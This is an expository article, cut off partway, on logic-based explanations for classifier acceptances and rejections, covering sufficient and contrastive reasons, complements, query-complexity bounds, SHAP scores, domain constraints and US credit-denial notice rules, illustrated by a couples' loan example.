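# Explaining both acceptances and rejections in binary classifiers: which guarantees carry over, and which do not

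## What it means to give reasons for a yes and for a no

A binary classifier takes a description of a case and answers yes or no. Spam filters, medical screening tests and automated credit decisions all work this way. Researchers in explainable AI have developed methods for explaining a single answer, and some of these methods come with a mathematical guarantee that the facts named in the explanation force the answer. Many such methods began as ways to explain a yes. Extending them to explain a no is trivial for some classifiers but takes a great deal of computation for others, and the difficulty depends a good deal on what kind of no the classifier gives.

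A binary classifier is a function $f$. Its input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ lists the values of $n$ features, such as a salary or an exam result, and its output $f(x)$ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call these positive and negative decisions in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. The definition covers only inputs and outputs, so it applies to both a handful of written rules and a trained model. Researchers have converted Bayesian network classifiers and some neural networks into logical circuits that make the same decisions, so questions about these models can be studied using the circuits.

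### A bank that lends to couples

A small example from Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, is enough to fix the ideas. A bank lends to a couple if the higher of their two salaries reaches a minimum and the younger partner is within an age limit. Four yes-or-no facts therefore settle the matter. Write $s_1 = 1$ if the first partner earns enough and $s_2 = 1$ if the second does, and write $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 1$ if the first and the second partner are young enough. With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the bank's rule is

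$$f = (s_1 \lor s_2) \land (a_1 \lor a_2).$$

The bank accepts a couple with all four properties. Two facts are enough to justify the decision, namely that the first partner earns enough and that the first partner is young enough. Together they make both brackets true, whatever the second partner's salary and age. Neither fact is enough alone, because if we knew only the first, both partners could still be too old, and if we knew only the second, both could still earn too little.

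A set of facts like this is a sufficient reason. For an input $v$, a set $S$ of features is a sufficient reason for the decision $f(v)$ if

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{j \in S} x_j = v_j\Big) \rightarrow f(x) = f(v)$$

and if the statement becomes false as soon as any feature leaves $S$. In words: every input that agrees with $v$ on the features in $S$ gets the same answer as $v$. The guarantee lies in "every input". It covers all combinations of values that the features can take, including combinations no applicant has ever had. Popular explanation tools such as LIME and Anchor do not promise this much. Darwiche and Hirth regard their output as an approximation to a sufficient reason, one that can leave out a feature the decision needs or carry along features it does not. Other papers call a sufficient reason a PI-explanation or an abductive explanation.

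Any pairing of one partner's salary with one partner's age is enough to guarantee this couple's acceptance, so the acceptance has four sufficient reasons. The bank rejects a second couple, who both earn enough but are both too old. This rejection has only one sufficient reason, which is that both partners are too old. The reason doesn't include their salaries, and it needs both ages because if only one were given, the other partner might have been young.

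A sufficient reason says what holds a decision in place. A rejected couple may be more interested in what would overturn it, and for that there is the contrastive explanation. A set $S$ of features is a contrastive explanation of $f(v)$ if

$$\exists x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{j \notin S} x_j = v_j\Big) \land f(x) \neq f(v)$$

and if, again, no feature can leave $S$ without making the statement false. Everything outside $S$ stays as it is, and some new values inside $S$ flip the answer. The older couple has two contrastive explanations, one for each partner: a younger first partner would have got them the loan, and so would a younger second partner. For the accepted couple it takes more to flip the answer. Both salaries would have to fall short, or both ages would have to exceed the limit.

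| Couple | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both earn enough, both young enough | acceptance | $\{s_1,a_1\}$, $\{s_1,a_2\}$, $\{s_2,a_1\}$, $\{s_2,a_2\}$ | $\{s_1,s_2\}$, $\{a_1,a_2\}$ |
| Both earn enough, both too old | rejection | $\{a_1,a_2\}$ | $\{a_1\}$, $\{a_2\}$ |

The four-to-one ratio is specific to this function and these couples. Darwiche and Hirth use a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a previous application, a high grade average or work experience. An applicant with all of these has three sufficient reasons for admission, each consisting of the exam and one other fact. An applicant with none of them has two sufficient reasons for rejection, the failed exam by itself and the combination of a first application, no high grade average and no work experience. The second reason counts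 even though it is longer, because without any one of its three facts, the other two would not guarantee rejection. "Smallest" in this literature usually means that nothing in the set is superfluous, so one decision can have smallest reasons of very different lengths.

A short contrastive explanation also does not imply a short sufficient reason. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) gives the parity function as the extreme case. This function accepts when an even number of its $n$ features equal 1. Changing any one feature flips the answer, so every decision has contrastive explanations of size one, but its only sufficient reason is the full list of $n$ values.

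### Three things called "reject"

Papers in this area use the word "reject" for three different events, sometimes without warning.

When the bank turns down the older couple, the classifier has returned 0 for the whole input. From here on, "rejection" means only a decision of this kind.

Suppose instead that a bank clerk sees only the papers a couple choose to hand in, and they hand in a single payslip showing a salary below the minimum. The clerk refuses it as evidence, but the couple may still qualify, because the other partner may earn plenty. In computer science, the clerk is a verifier, a person or program that decides from the submitted evidence alone, and the refusal is again usually called "reject". The theory of computation uses the word similarly. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, describes one class of problems using machines that can follow many computation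 paths and that have more accepting than rejecting paths. A single rejecting path does not determine the machine's overall answer.

Finally, a classifier may give no answer. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) deals with linear models that have a "reject option", more clearly called abstention, which means they withhold the label from inputs close to the boundary between the two classes. The designer picks the width of this zone by minimising $E + w_r R$, where $E$ is the share of inputs that the model labels wrongly, $R$ is the share left without a label, and $w_r$ is the penalty for withholding a label. A low penalty yields fewer errors and more unanswered cases. Lenders also use abstention. In its official commentary on one of its credit rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) discusses applications whose score falls into a "gray band" and which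 then go to a person for judgement. If that person denies the credit, the lender has to draw its stated reasons from both the scoring and the human review.

### "Not shown" and "shown not to be"

A rejection can come about in two different ways, as rule lists show. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give a list for two features: if $x_1$, accept; otherwise, if $x_2$, accept; otherwise, reject. The last line is the default rule. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, define a default rule as one that has no conditions and applies when no other rule fires. *RCProb* (2026), a newer method that extracts rules from ensembles of decision trees, also completes its rule sets with a default.

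With this list, an accepted applicant can point to the rule that fired, but a rejected applicant can only say that no rule matched. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also give an unordered set of rules, with the same two rules for acceptance and a third that rejects if neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ holds. The two versions agree on all four possible inputs, but only the second gives rejection its own conditions that somebody could check.

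The bank could write its policy in either style. One version has four accepting rules, one for each pairing of a salary with an age, and a default that rejects everybody else. When the older couple applies, the record lists four rules that did not apply, but it does not state that both partners are too old. The other version adds two rejecting rules, one for couples who are both too old and one for couples who both earn too little. These two rules reject every couple that the default would have rejected.

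Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel study formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which accept an input if at least one of several "and" conditions, called terms, is true of it. Any true term explains why the input was accepted. But every term is false of a rejected input, so the explanation for a rejection has to come from the terms of the complement, the classifier with its two answers swapped. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a DNF interpretable only if both it and its complement can be written with short terms.

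When a classifier sees the whole input, a default rejection has a reason even if nobody has written it down. Darwiche and Hirth prove that every decision has at least one sufficient reason. Informally, the full list of feature values always fixes the answer, and one can remove features from that list until removing any other would leave the answer unfixed. This holds for both 0 and 1. The older couple's rejection under the default rule therefore has a sufficient reason, just as any acceptance does, and the open question is how much work it takes to find it.

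The clerk with the payslip is in a worse position, because no amount of computing on one payslip will reveal what the other partner earns. The clerk is like a one-class verifier, which can only accept or refuse evidence for one class. A "no" from such a verifier means only that the evidence did not show the answer to be 1, which does not establish that it is 0.

US credit regulation contains nearly the same distinction. According to the CFPB's commentary, a lender that lacks enough data to decide on an incomplete application may deny it and give the incompleteness as the reason. If the lender has enough data despite the gaps and denies credit on the merits, it must give specific reasons and may not cite the missing information.

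Even on the side that has rules, a rule that fires is not automatically a sufficient reason, because it can have more conditions than needed or, in an ordered list, too few. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show a list in which the rule behind one acceptance has four conditions, although two of them already guarantee acceptance. Another of their lists first rejects inputs with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, then accepts those with $x_3 \neq 1$, and rejects the rest. The second rule accepts the input $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, $x_3 = 0$, but $x_3 = 0$ alone does not guarantee acceptance, since the first rule would reject the same input with $x_1 = 1$. The sufficient reason must also include $x_1 = 0$, which the accepting rule does not mention.

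Siala and colleagues trace the problem with unordered rule sets to negative overlap, where two rules with different answers can fire on the same input. Without such overlaps, a person can read a valid explanation off the rules by hand. In their experiments, the rule sets that well-known machine-learning toolkits produced often had them. Explicit rules for both acceptances and rejections therefore help, but they don't guarantee a valid explanation for either.

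### Why the two sides got unequal treatment

A DNF lists the ways an input can be accepted, and learning algorithms tend to follow that structure. *Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* (Aiolli, Bergamin and colleagues, 2022), for instance, splits the accepted training examples into groups and gives each group the most specific rule that fits it and excludes all the rejected examples. The rejected examples keep the rules from becoming too broad, but no rule describes them. Theoretical work also often starts with acceptances. Cooper and Marques-Silva first prove their results on finding a sufficient reason for positive decisions, then cover negative ones in a separate section. The proof carries over almost word for word, but the computation needed to find a reason may differ.

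Lending law, by contrast, requires more explanation for a denial than for an approval. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. Handing over the credit card or the money counts as notice of approval. A consumer who is denied must ordinarily get a written notice with either the specific reasons or an explanation of the right to ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and the lender can't just state that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score", which is the kind of explanation the default rule gives for a no.

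This duty is still in force. The CFPB's July 2026 guide for its examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), sets it out in full. The April and May 2026 changes to the regulation, listed in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, concern other matters, mainly the standard for discrimination and the data that lenders report on small-business loans. One change removed "denial-reason data" from those reports, but not from the notices that applicants receive. Some states are adding their own duties. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct errors.

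The federal rule uses "reason" more loosely than either definition above. The commentary requires the stated factors to be ones the lender actually scored, and it advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. One approved method is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed. That method does not check whether the chosen factors would force a denial regardless of the rest of the application, or whether improving them would reverse the denial. (The bank's age limit would raise a separate problem, because the examiners' guide does not let a scoring system count an elderly applicant's age against them.) A lender can therefore meet its legal duty to explain a denial without giving a sufficient reason or a contrastive explanation.

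## What logic proves about the two kinds of reason

The definition of a sufficient reason requires only that $f(x)$ equal $f(v)$, so it applies to rejections as well as acceptances. But the logical theory behind it is based on implicants, which concern acceptances. An implicant of a classifier $f$ is a set of feature values such that $f$ accepts every input that has them. It is prime if removing any value leaves a set that is not an implicant.

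The theory extends to rejections through the complement, $\bar f(x) = 1 - f(x)$, because values that force $f$ to reject force $\bar f$ to accept. So the sufficient reasons for accepting an input are the prime implicants of $f$ that the input satisfies, and the sufficient reasons for rejecting it are the prime implicants of $\bar f$ that it satisfies. Darwiche and Hirth write $\Delta_\alpha$ for the classifier's formula if the decision on input $\alpha$ is positive and for its negation if the decision is negative, and prove each theorem once, for $\Delta_\alpha$. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, also use one formula for the accepted inputs and its negation for the rejected ones.

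For the bank that lends to couples, with ¬ for "not", swapping the answers gives

$$\bar f = (\lnot s_1 \land \lnot s_2) \lor (\lnot a_1 \land \lnot a_2).$$

The prime implicants of $f$ are the four salary-and-age pairings. The prime implicants of $\bar f$ are the two brackets above, one for both partners earning too little and one for both being too old. The older couple satisfies only the second bracket, so they have one sufficient reason. A couple that fails on all four facts satisfies both brackets, so they have two.

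Any theorem about reasons for acceptance that holds for every classifier also applies to reasons for rejection, because the rejections under $f$ are the acceptances under $\bar f$. A theorem that assumes $f$ has a particular form, such as a DNF with few terms, may not carry over, because $\bar f$ may lack that form. Most of the differences between the guarantees for acceptances and rejections arise for this reason.

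Either list of prime implicants determines the whole classifier. Cooper and Marques-Silva point out that $f$ accepts exactly the inputs that satisfy at least one reason for acceptance, which are also exactly the inputs that satisfy no reason for rejection. But a list can determine every decision and still omit some of the reasons for those decisions. For example, the two terms of the classifier $(x \land y) \lor (\lnot x \land z)$ cover all the accepted inputs, but $y \land z$ is also a prime implicant, since $x$ makes no difference when $y$ and $z$ are both true. Darwiche and Hirth warn that such "redundant" prime implicants matter for explanation. Likewise, a bank could list enough rejecting rules to cover every rejected applicant and still leave out a reason that some applicant could have been given.

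### Complete reasons and necessary reasons

A couple with four sufficient reasons may prefer a single explanation of why they got the loan. Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the couple who meet every condition, the complete reason is $(s_1 \lor s_2) \land (a_1 \lor a_2)$, which is the bank's whole rule. For the older couple, it is $\lnot a_1 \land \lnot a_2$.

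Darwiche and Hirth prove that the prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the sufficient reasons that were joined to form it, so no sufficient reason is lost. In the example with $x$, $y$ and $z$, the extra prime implicant arose because one term contained $x$ and the other $\lnot x$. This can't happen with the sufficient reasons for a single decision, because they all describe the same input and so never contain both a variable and its negation.

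They reserve the word "because" for decisions whose complete reason is a single set of facts. The bank rejected the older couple because both partners are too old. The word doesn't apply to the couple who meet every condition, since several sets of facts would each have been enough for acceptance. This difference doesn't depend on whether the bank accepts or rejects. If only the first partner earns enough and only the first partner is young enough, the bank accepts because of those two facts. A couple who fail on everything are rejected for two separate reasons, so "because" doesn't apply to them either.

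They also give a meaning to "even if" statements. The bank would accept the first couple even if the second partner were poor and too old, because the first partner earns enough and is young enough. It would reject the couple who fail on everything even if both got large pay rises, because both would still be too old.

A feature value is necessary for a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason for it. Both ages are necessary for the older couple's rejection, while the couple who meet every condition have no necessary feature. Darwiche and Hirth prove that changing exactly one necessary feature always flips the decision. If it did not, the remaining feature values would fix the decision by themselves, so some sufficient reason would leave out the changed feature, and that feature would not be necessary. The converse also holds for yes-or-no features, so in that case the necessary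 features are exactly the contrastive explanations of size one.

Changing one necessary feature flips the decision, but changing two at once can leave it the same. Darwiche and Hirth use a classifier that accepts if $Z$ is true and $X$ and $Y$ agree. When all three are true, all three are necessary, and changing $X$ alone leads to a rejection. Changing both $X$ and $Y$ leads to an acceptance again, but for a different reason. The same can happen with a rejection. If $X$ is true, $Y$ is false and $Z$ is true, the classifier rejects because $X$ and $Y$ differ, and they still differ after both change.

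Darwiche and Marquis study inputs where changing one feature flips the answer, which they call boundary models. Each such flip pairs one accepted input with one rejected input, so the total number of necessary features is the same for accepted inputs as for rejected ones. The bank accepts 9 of the 16 possible combinations of facts and rejects 7, and each group has 12 necessary features in total.

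### Every reason for a yes conflicts with every reason for a no

Let $A$ be a sufficient reason for some acceptance and $R$ a sufficient reason for some rejection, possibly of a different input. Then $A$ and $R$ give different values to at least one feature.

Suppose that $A$ and $R$ disagree on no feature. Then some input has all the values in $A$ and all the values in $R$, with any values for the remaining features. The classifier must accept this input because it contains $A$ and reject it because it contains $R$. No function can do both, so $A$ and $R$ must disagree on at least one feature.

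*Decision Trees, Certificate Complexity, and Håstad's Switching Lemma* (Beame and Birnbaum, 2008) states that any two sets of values that force opposite answers conflict on at least one feature, whether or not the sets are minimal. In the loan example, "the first partner earns enough and is young enough" conflicts with "both are too old" on the first partner's age, and with "both earn too little" on the first partner's salary. If a bank gives one applicant a reason for a yes and another a reason for a no, it can always point to a fact on which the two applicants differ, provided both reasons are sufficient.

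### How many questions settle a decision

The conflict lemma limits how many facts a bank has to check. Suppose the clerk checks one feature at a time and may choose the next one in light of the answers so far. Such a plan is a decision tree. Let $D$ be the number of questions that the best possible plan needs in the worst case. Let $C_1$ be the size of the shortest sufficient reason for an acceptance, taken for the accepted input where that shortest reason is longest, and let $C_0$ be the same for rejections:

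$$C_1 = \max_{x:\,f(x)=1}\ \min\{|S| : S \text{ is a sufficient reason for } f(x)\}.$$

Then

$$\max(C_0, C_1) \;\le\; D \;\le\; C_0 \cdot C_1.$$

The left half is easy to prove. Once the clerk knows the decision, the answers collected so far determine it, so they contain a sufficient reason at most as long as the list of questions asked.

For the right half, the clerk works in rounds. In each round, the clerk picks an input that the classifier accepts and that fits all the answers so far, takes its shortest sufficient reason, and checks every feature in that reason that is still unknown. Each round takes at most $C_1$ questions. If all the values match, the decision is an acceptance and the clerk stops. If no accepted input fits the answers so far, the decision is a rejection.

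Otherwise, the clerk has still uncovered at least one new feature of the shortest reason $R$ for any rejected input that remains possible. By the lemma, $R$ conflicts with the reason just checked on at least one feature. The clerk cannot have known that feature before the round, because both reasons fitted all the earlier answers. Since $R$ has at most $C_0$ features, after $C_0$ rounds the clerk has uncovered the whole reason for any rejected input that is still possible, and that forces a rejection. If no rejected input is still possible, the decision is an acceptance.

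In the loan example $C_0$ and $C_1$ are both 2, so four questions suffice. All four can also be necessary, as Buhrman and de Wolf (2000) note in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* for a function with the same formula as the bank's. If the first fact checked in each pair is false, and the second is true in whichever pair the clerk finishes first, the decision depends on the fourth answer. Their survey also includes larger cases in which the bound is exact. For example, a classifier that requires at least one true feature from each of $k$ groups of $k$ has $C_0 = C_1 = k$, and a plan for it may have to check all $k^2$ features.

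According to the encyclopedia article *Decision tree model*, three sets of researchers found the underlying result independently: Blum and Impagliazzo, Hartmanis and Hemachandra, and Tardos (1989), in *Query complexity, or why is it difficult to separate NP^A ∩ coNP^A from P^A by random oracles A?* They wanted to know how much harder it is to find an answer than to confirm it once shown the right facts, and none of them was working on explanations.

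Having short reasons on only one side does not guarantee a shallow decision tree. If a classifier accepts whenever any of its $n$ features is true, one feature is enough to justify an acceptance, but justifying a rejection takes all $n$, and a decision tree must check all $n$ in the worst case. This is a further argument for the interpretable DNFs of Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, which have short terms on both sides. If no term on either side has more than $k$ features, then $C_0$ and $C_1$ are at most $k$, and a decision tree can classify any input with at most $k^2$ questions, however many features there are.

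### 1,024 reasons against 10

The lemma forces the two kinds of reason to overlap, but it does not make them equal in number or length. Suppose that the bank has $n$ requirements instead of two, and that either partner can meet each of them:

$$f = (x_1 \lor y_1) \land (x_2 \lor y_2) \land \dots \land (x_n \lor y_n).$$

If both partners in a couple meet all $n$ requirements, a sufficient reason for their acceptance must include, for each requirement, the fact that one of the partners meets it. Either partner will do, so there are $2^n$ reasons of $n$ facts each. If neither partner meets any requirement, both partners failing any one requirement is enough to force the rejection, so there are $n$ reasons of two facts each.

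| Requirements | Reasons for accepting the all-true couple | Reasons for rejecting the all-false couple |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, with 2 facts each | 2, with 2 facts each |
| 5 | 32, with 5 facts each | 5, with 2 facts each |
| 10 | 1,024, with 10 facts each | 10, with 2 facts each |

A program that lists all the reasons for a decision would print ten short lines for the one couple and over a thousand long ones for the other. The bound on questions is still only $C_0 \cdot C_1 = 2n$, the number of features.

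Rejections can also be the more complicated side. Another bank might lend if there is at least one requirement that both partners meet. Under its rule, $(x_1 \land y_1) \lor \dots \lor (x_n \land y_n)$, the all-true couple has $n$ reasons of size two, and the all-false couple has $2^n$ reasons of size $n$, because a reason for rejection must include a failure from every pair.

Some classifiers are symmetric between acceptances and rejections. Cooper and Marques-Silva mention an election with $n = 2k - 1$ voters, where a candidate needs $k$ votes to win and each vote is a feature. If the candidate wins with $m$ votes, any $k$ of those votes are a sufficient reason, so there are $\binom{m}{k}$ reasons. With nine voters, $k = 5$, so seven votes in favour give 21 reasons for winning, and seven votes against give 21 reasons for losing, each consisting of five votes.

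### High values and low values

The bank's rule is monotone, meaning that raising a feature value can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Its reasons for acceptance therefore consist only of conditions met, and its reasons for rejection only of conditions failed.

To see why, suppose that a sufficient reason for an acceptance contained $x_i = 0$. Every input with $x_i = 0$ and the other values in the reason is accepted. Because the classifier is monotone, raising $x_i$ to 1 cannot change that. The other values therefore guarantee acceptance whatever $x_i$ is, so $x_i = 0$ did not belong in the reason. The same argument with 0 and 1 swapped shows that a sufficient reason for a rejection contains no 1s. Buhrman and de Wolf use this fact to prove that if we take any sufficient reason for a rejection and set every feature outside it to 1, the value that favors acceptance, then changing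 any single feature in the reason flips the decision. The same holds for an acceptance if the features outside the reason are set to 0. Every sufficient reason of a monotone classifier is therefore the only sufficient reason for some input, and in Darwiche and Hirth's sense the classifier decides that input "because" of it.

When the features are numbers rather than yes-or-no facts, a reason for acceptance is a list of minimum values, and a reason for rejection is a list of maximum values. For example, if a salary of 40,000 and a certain exam score guarantee the loan, so do any higher salary and score.

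Cooper and Marques-Silva note that monotonicity is desirable where a classifier must not favour a less qualified candidate over a better one, and that developers have imposed it even on neural networks. But whether a rule is monotone depends on how its features are coded. The bank's rule is monotone because $a_1 = 1$ means "young enough". It would not be monotone if age were coded in years, since a couple can be refused the loan for being older. In another of their examples, the bank counts it in a couple's favour if one partner is above a minimum age, and also if one is below a maximum age. Getting older can then help or hurt an application, and no recoding of age as a single rising number makes the rule monotone.

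"High" need not mean morally better either. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) describes a lender that accepts applicants who are employed and are either male or own property. Alice is employed and rents her home, and the lender rejects her. The only sufficient reason for the rejection is that she is neither male nor an owner. Being male or owning property would each have reversed the decision on its own, so each is a contrastive explanation. The classifier is monotone in "male" even though it is plainly biased.

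The same lender's acceptances can also reveal the bias, as Darwiche and Hirth's theory predicts. An employed man who owns his home has two sufficient reasons for acceptance: employment with home ownership, and employment with being male. A woman in his position would also get the loan, so the decision to accept him did not depend on gender. But a sufficient reason contains nothing superfluous, so if "male" belongs to one, there must be two applicants who differ only in gender and get different decisions, and Alice is one of them.

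### What is present and what is missing

*Explanations Based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) cites, separates what is present in an input from what is absent. A pertinent positive is a smallest part of what is present that still gets the same class when everything else is blank. A pertinent negative is a smallest addition that would change the class. In a handwritten 1, the strokes are pertinent positives, and the missing top bar that would make it a 7 is a pertinent negative. The method looks for both by numerical optimisation and does not check every possible input, so it lacks the guarantee that a sufficient reason has.

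For a monotone classifier with yes-or-no features, pertinent positives roughly correspond to acceptances and pertinent negatives to rejections. Adding features to an accepted input can never flip the decision, so an acceptance has no pertinent negatives. A rejection has only a trivial pertinent positive, the empty set, because the blank input is also rejected. Only the features Alice lacks therefore help explain her rejection.

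Other classifiers can mix presences and absences in a single reason. For example, if a doctor prescribes a medicine to people who have the flu and are not pregnant, a reason for acceptance contains one presence and one absence. A classifier must be monotone for its reasons for acceptance to contain only presences and its reasons for rejection only absences.

### Scores that merely change sign

Much of the explanation software in use gives each feature a number instead of naming a set of features. The best-known numbers of this kind are Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share out the winnings of a team. Researchers call them SHAP scores when they apply them to classifiers, as Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, do. For an input $v$, let $w(S)$ be the average of $f$ when the features in $S$ keep their values from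 $v$ and the others vary at random. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(f) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S)\big),$$

the average change from fixing $i$ after some of the other features.

Swapping the answers replaces $w(S)$ by $1 - w(S)$. The ones cancel in each difference, and what remains is

$$\phi_i(1 - f) = -\phi_i(f).$$

If each of the bank's four facts is true half the time, independently of the others, then each of the older couple's salaries scores about $+0.07$ and each of their ages about $-0.35$. If the question is why the couple were refused, rather than why they were not accepted, the signs reverse, giving $-0.07$ and $+0.35$. Acceptances and rejections both always have four scores, so an imbalance like 1,024 against 10 cannot occur.

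The scores do not show which facts together guarantee a decision. For the couple who meet every condition, all four facts score $7/64$, or about 0.11, so the scores do not distinguish one pair of facts from another. Yet one partner's salary and one partner's age together force an acceptance, while the two salaries do not.

### When some inputs cannot occur

So far every combination of feature values has counted as a possible input, but real features often constrain one another. A person's years of employment can't exceed their age, and a university may require students to take a prerequisite before an advanced course. A sufficient reason is longer than it needs to be if it includes conditions only to rule out impossible inputs.

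Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat the classifier $f$ as undefined on impossible inputs. The constraint $\kappa$ is a formula true of exactly the possible inputs. A set of values then justifies an acceptance if $f$ accepts every possible input that has them. This can make reasons much shorter. If $f$ accepts only when all of $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are true, the only reason for an acceptance without constraints has $n$ facts. If $\kappa$ allows $x_1$ to be true only when all the others are, $x_1$ alone is enough. Gorji and Rubin prove that each reason computed without constraints contains, or equals, a reason computed with them.

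Existing programs need a classifier that answers on every input, so reusing them requires assigning answers to the impossible inputs. For acceptances, Gorji and Rubin show that these inputs should count as accepted, which gives the classifier $\kappa \rightarrow f$ ("if the input is possible, then $f$ accepts it"). Counting them as rejected looks more natural, but it gives $\kappa \land f$ and longer reasons. They handle rejections through the complement, swapping the answers on the possible inputs and then explaining an acceptance. The reasons for a rejection are therefore the prime implicants of $\kappa \rightarrow \bar f$. This formula is the complement of $\kappa \land f$, so when explaining a rejection, the impossible inputs must count as rejected, the opposite of the choice for acceptances.

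In their example of a company that shortlists graduates, the reasons for a rejection depend on whether students with impossible course combinations count as accepted or rejected. The features are courses in logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. Every student takes probability or logic, AI requires probability, and knowledge representation requires AI or logic. Among possible students, the classifier accepts those who took knowledge representation and those who took AI without logic. Consider a student who took only probability and was rejected. If impossible students count as rejected, the rejection has two sufficient reasons. One is that the student took neither knowledge representation nor AI. The other is that the student took neither logic nor AI, which is enough because such a student could not have enrolled in knowledge representation. If impossible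 students count as accepted, neither reason is sufficient. The only sufficient reason is then that the student took probability but neither knowledge representation nor AI, so having taken a course becomes part of the reason for the rejection.

Cooper and Marques-Silva make a mistake on this point. They consider a medicine that doctors may prescribe to anyone with the flu except pregnant women, under the constraint that no men are pregnant. Alice, who is pregnant, does not get it. Bob, a man with the flu, does. Their definition, which checks only possible inputs, correctly gives Alice's pregnancy as the reason for her rejection, without adding that she is a woman. It also correctly gives two reasons for Bob's acceptance: he has the flu and is not pregnant, or he has the flu and is a man.

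Their Proposition 9 then states that explaining a classifier $\tau$ under constraints $C$ is the same as explaining $\tau \lor \lnot C$ without constraints. That is the same formula as $\kappa \rightarrow f$ in other letters, and they state it for both decisions. For Bob it works. For Alice it does not, because $\tau \lor \lnot C$ accepts pregnant men. "Pregnant" alone then no longer forces a rejection, and her reason grows to "pregnant and a woman", which contradicts their own example. The derivation rests on the equivalence

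$$C \land A \rightarrow B \;\equiv\; A \rightarrow (B \lor \lnot C),$$

where $B$ means "the decision is $c$". When $c$ is an acceptance, $B$ is $\tau$ and the proposition follows. When $c$ is a rejection, $B$ is $\lnot\tau$, and the right-hand side becomes $A \rightarrow \lnot(\tau \land C)$. So the classifier to use for Alice is $\tau \land C$.

Proposition 14, on contrastive explanations, has the same fault and gives an odder result. Suppose Alice also has the flu. Under $\tau \lor \lnot C$, changing only her gender would produce a pregnant man and flip the decision, so her being a woman would count as a contrastive explanation. Under $\tau \land C$, her pregnancy is the only contrastive explanation. Cooper and Marques-Silva do not make this mistake with score-based classifiers. They correctly add an infinite amount to the score of an impossible input when explaining an acceptance and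 subtract it when explaining a rejection.

No single way of filling in the answers can serve both Alice's and Bob's decisions. Bob's second reason, flu and male, applies to an imaginary pregnant man with the flu, so it is sufficient only if the completed classifier accepts him. Alice's reason, pregnant, also applies to him, but it is sufficient only if the completed classifier rejects him. The classifier cannot do both, so at least one of the two reasons is not sufficient.

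The same patient is a counterexample to the conflict lemma. "Flu and male" and "pregnant" give opposite decisions but do not disagree on any feature, although no possible person satisfies both. Under constraints, the lemma holds only in a weaker form, in which a reason for acceptance and a reason for rejection either conflict on a feature or cannot occur together.

The bound on questions also fails. Suppose a ball lies in exactly one of $2n$ boxes, half in a left-hand row and half in a right-hand row, and the classifier accepts if the ball is on the left. Every decision has a sufficient reason of size one, namely the box with the ball in it, so $C_0 \cdot C_1 = 1$. But somebody who opens boxes one by one may find $n$ of them empty before knowing which row holds the ball.

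Checking only the possible inputs avoids having to fill in answers for impossible ones. Liu and Lorini do this by leaving impossible inputs out of their model. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) also starts from a definition that is worded the same way for every class and requires every possible input with the stated values to get the same decision as the input in question. There is then no need to choose between $\kappa \rightarrow f$ and $\kappa \land f$, and Alice and Bob both get the right reasons.

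Cooper and Amgoud find a different fault in this definition, which affects both acceptances and rejections. Reasons can multiply when the values of some features determine the value of another. Suppose a classifier accepts exactly when the last of eleven features is true, and that feature is true exactly when at least five of the other ten are. When all eleven are true, the obvious reason for the acceptance is the last feature. But any five of the others guarantee that it is true, so there are 252 further reasons of five features each. When all eleven are false, any six of the others guarantee a rejection, which adds 210 reasons to the obvious one.

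Their remedy is to discard a reason if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. In the example, this leaves only the last feature as the reason for both the acceptance and the rejection. For Bob, "flu and not pregnant" covers every man with the flu and many women, so "flu and male", which mentions a feature that is not in the doctors' rule, is discarded. Gorji and Rubin had considered such a requirement in an earlier version of their work, *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021), but decided against it because the reason that covers more inputs is sometimes longer.

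## What complexity theory proves about the cost of each explanation

The argument that every decision has at least one sufficient reason also gives a method for finding one. The method starts with all the input's feature values and removes, one at a time, each value that isn't needed to guarantee the decision.

For the couple who meet all the bank's conditions, suppose the method tries to drop the features in the order $s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2$. It drops $s_1$ because the other three facts still guarantee the loan. It keeps $s_2$ because without it both salaries could be too low. It drops $a_1$ because $s_2$ and $a_2$ are enough, and it then has to keep $a_2$. The result is $\{s_2, a_2\}$, while the reverse order gives $\{s_1, a_1\}$. For the older couple, the method drops both salaries and keeps both ages.

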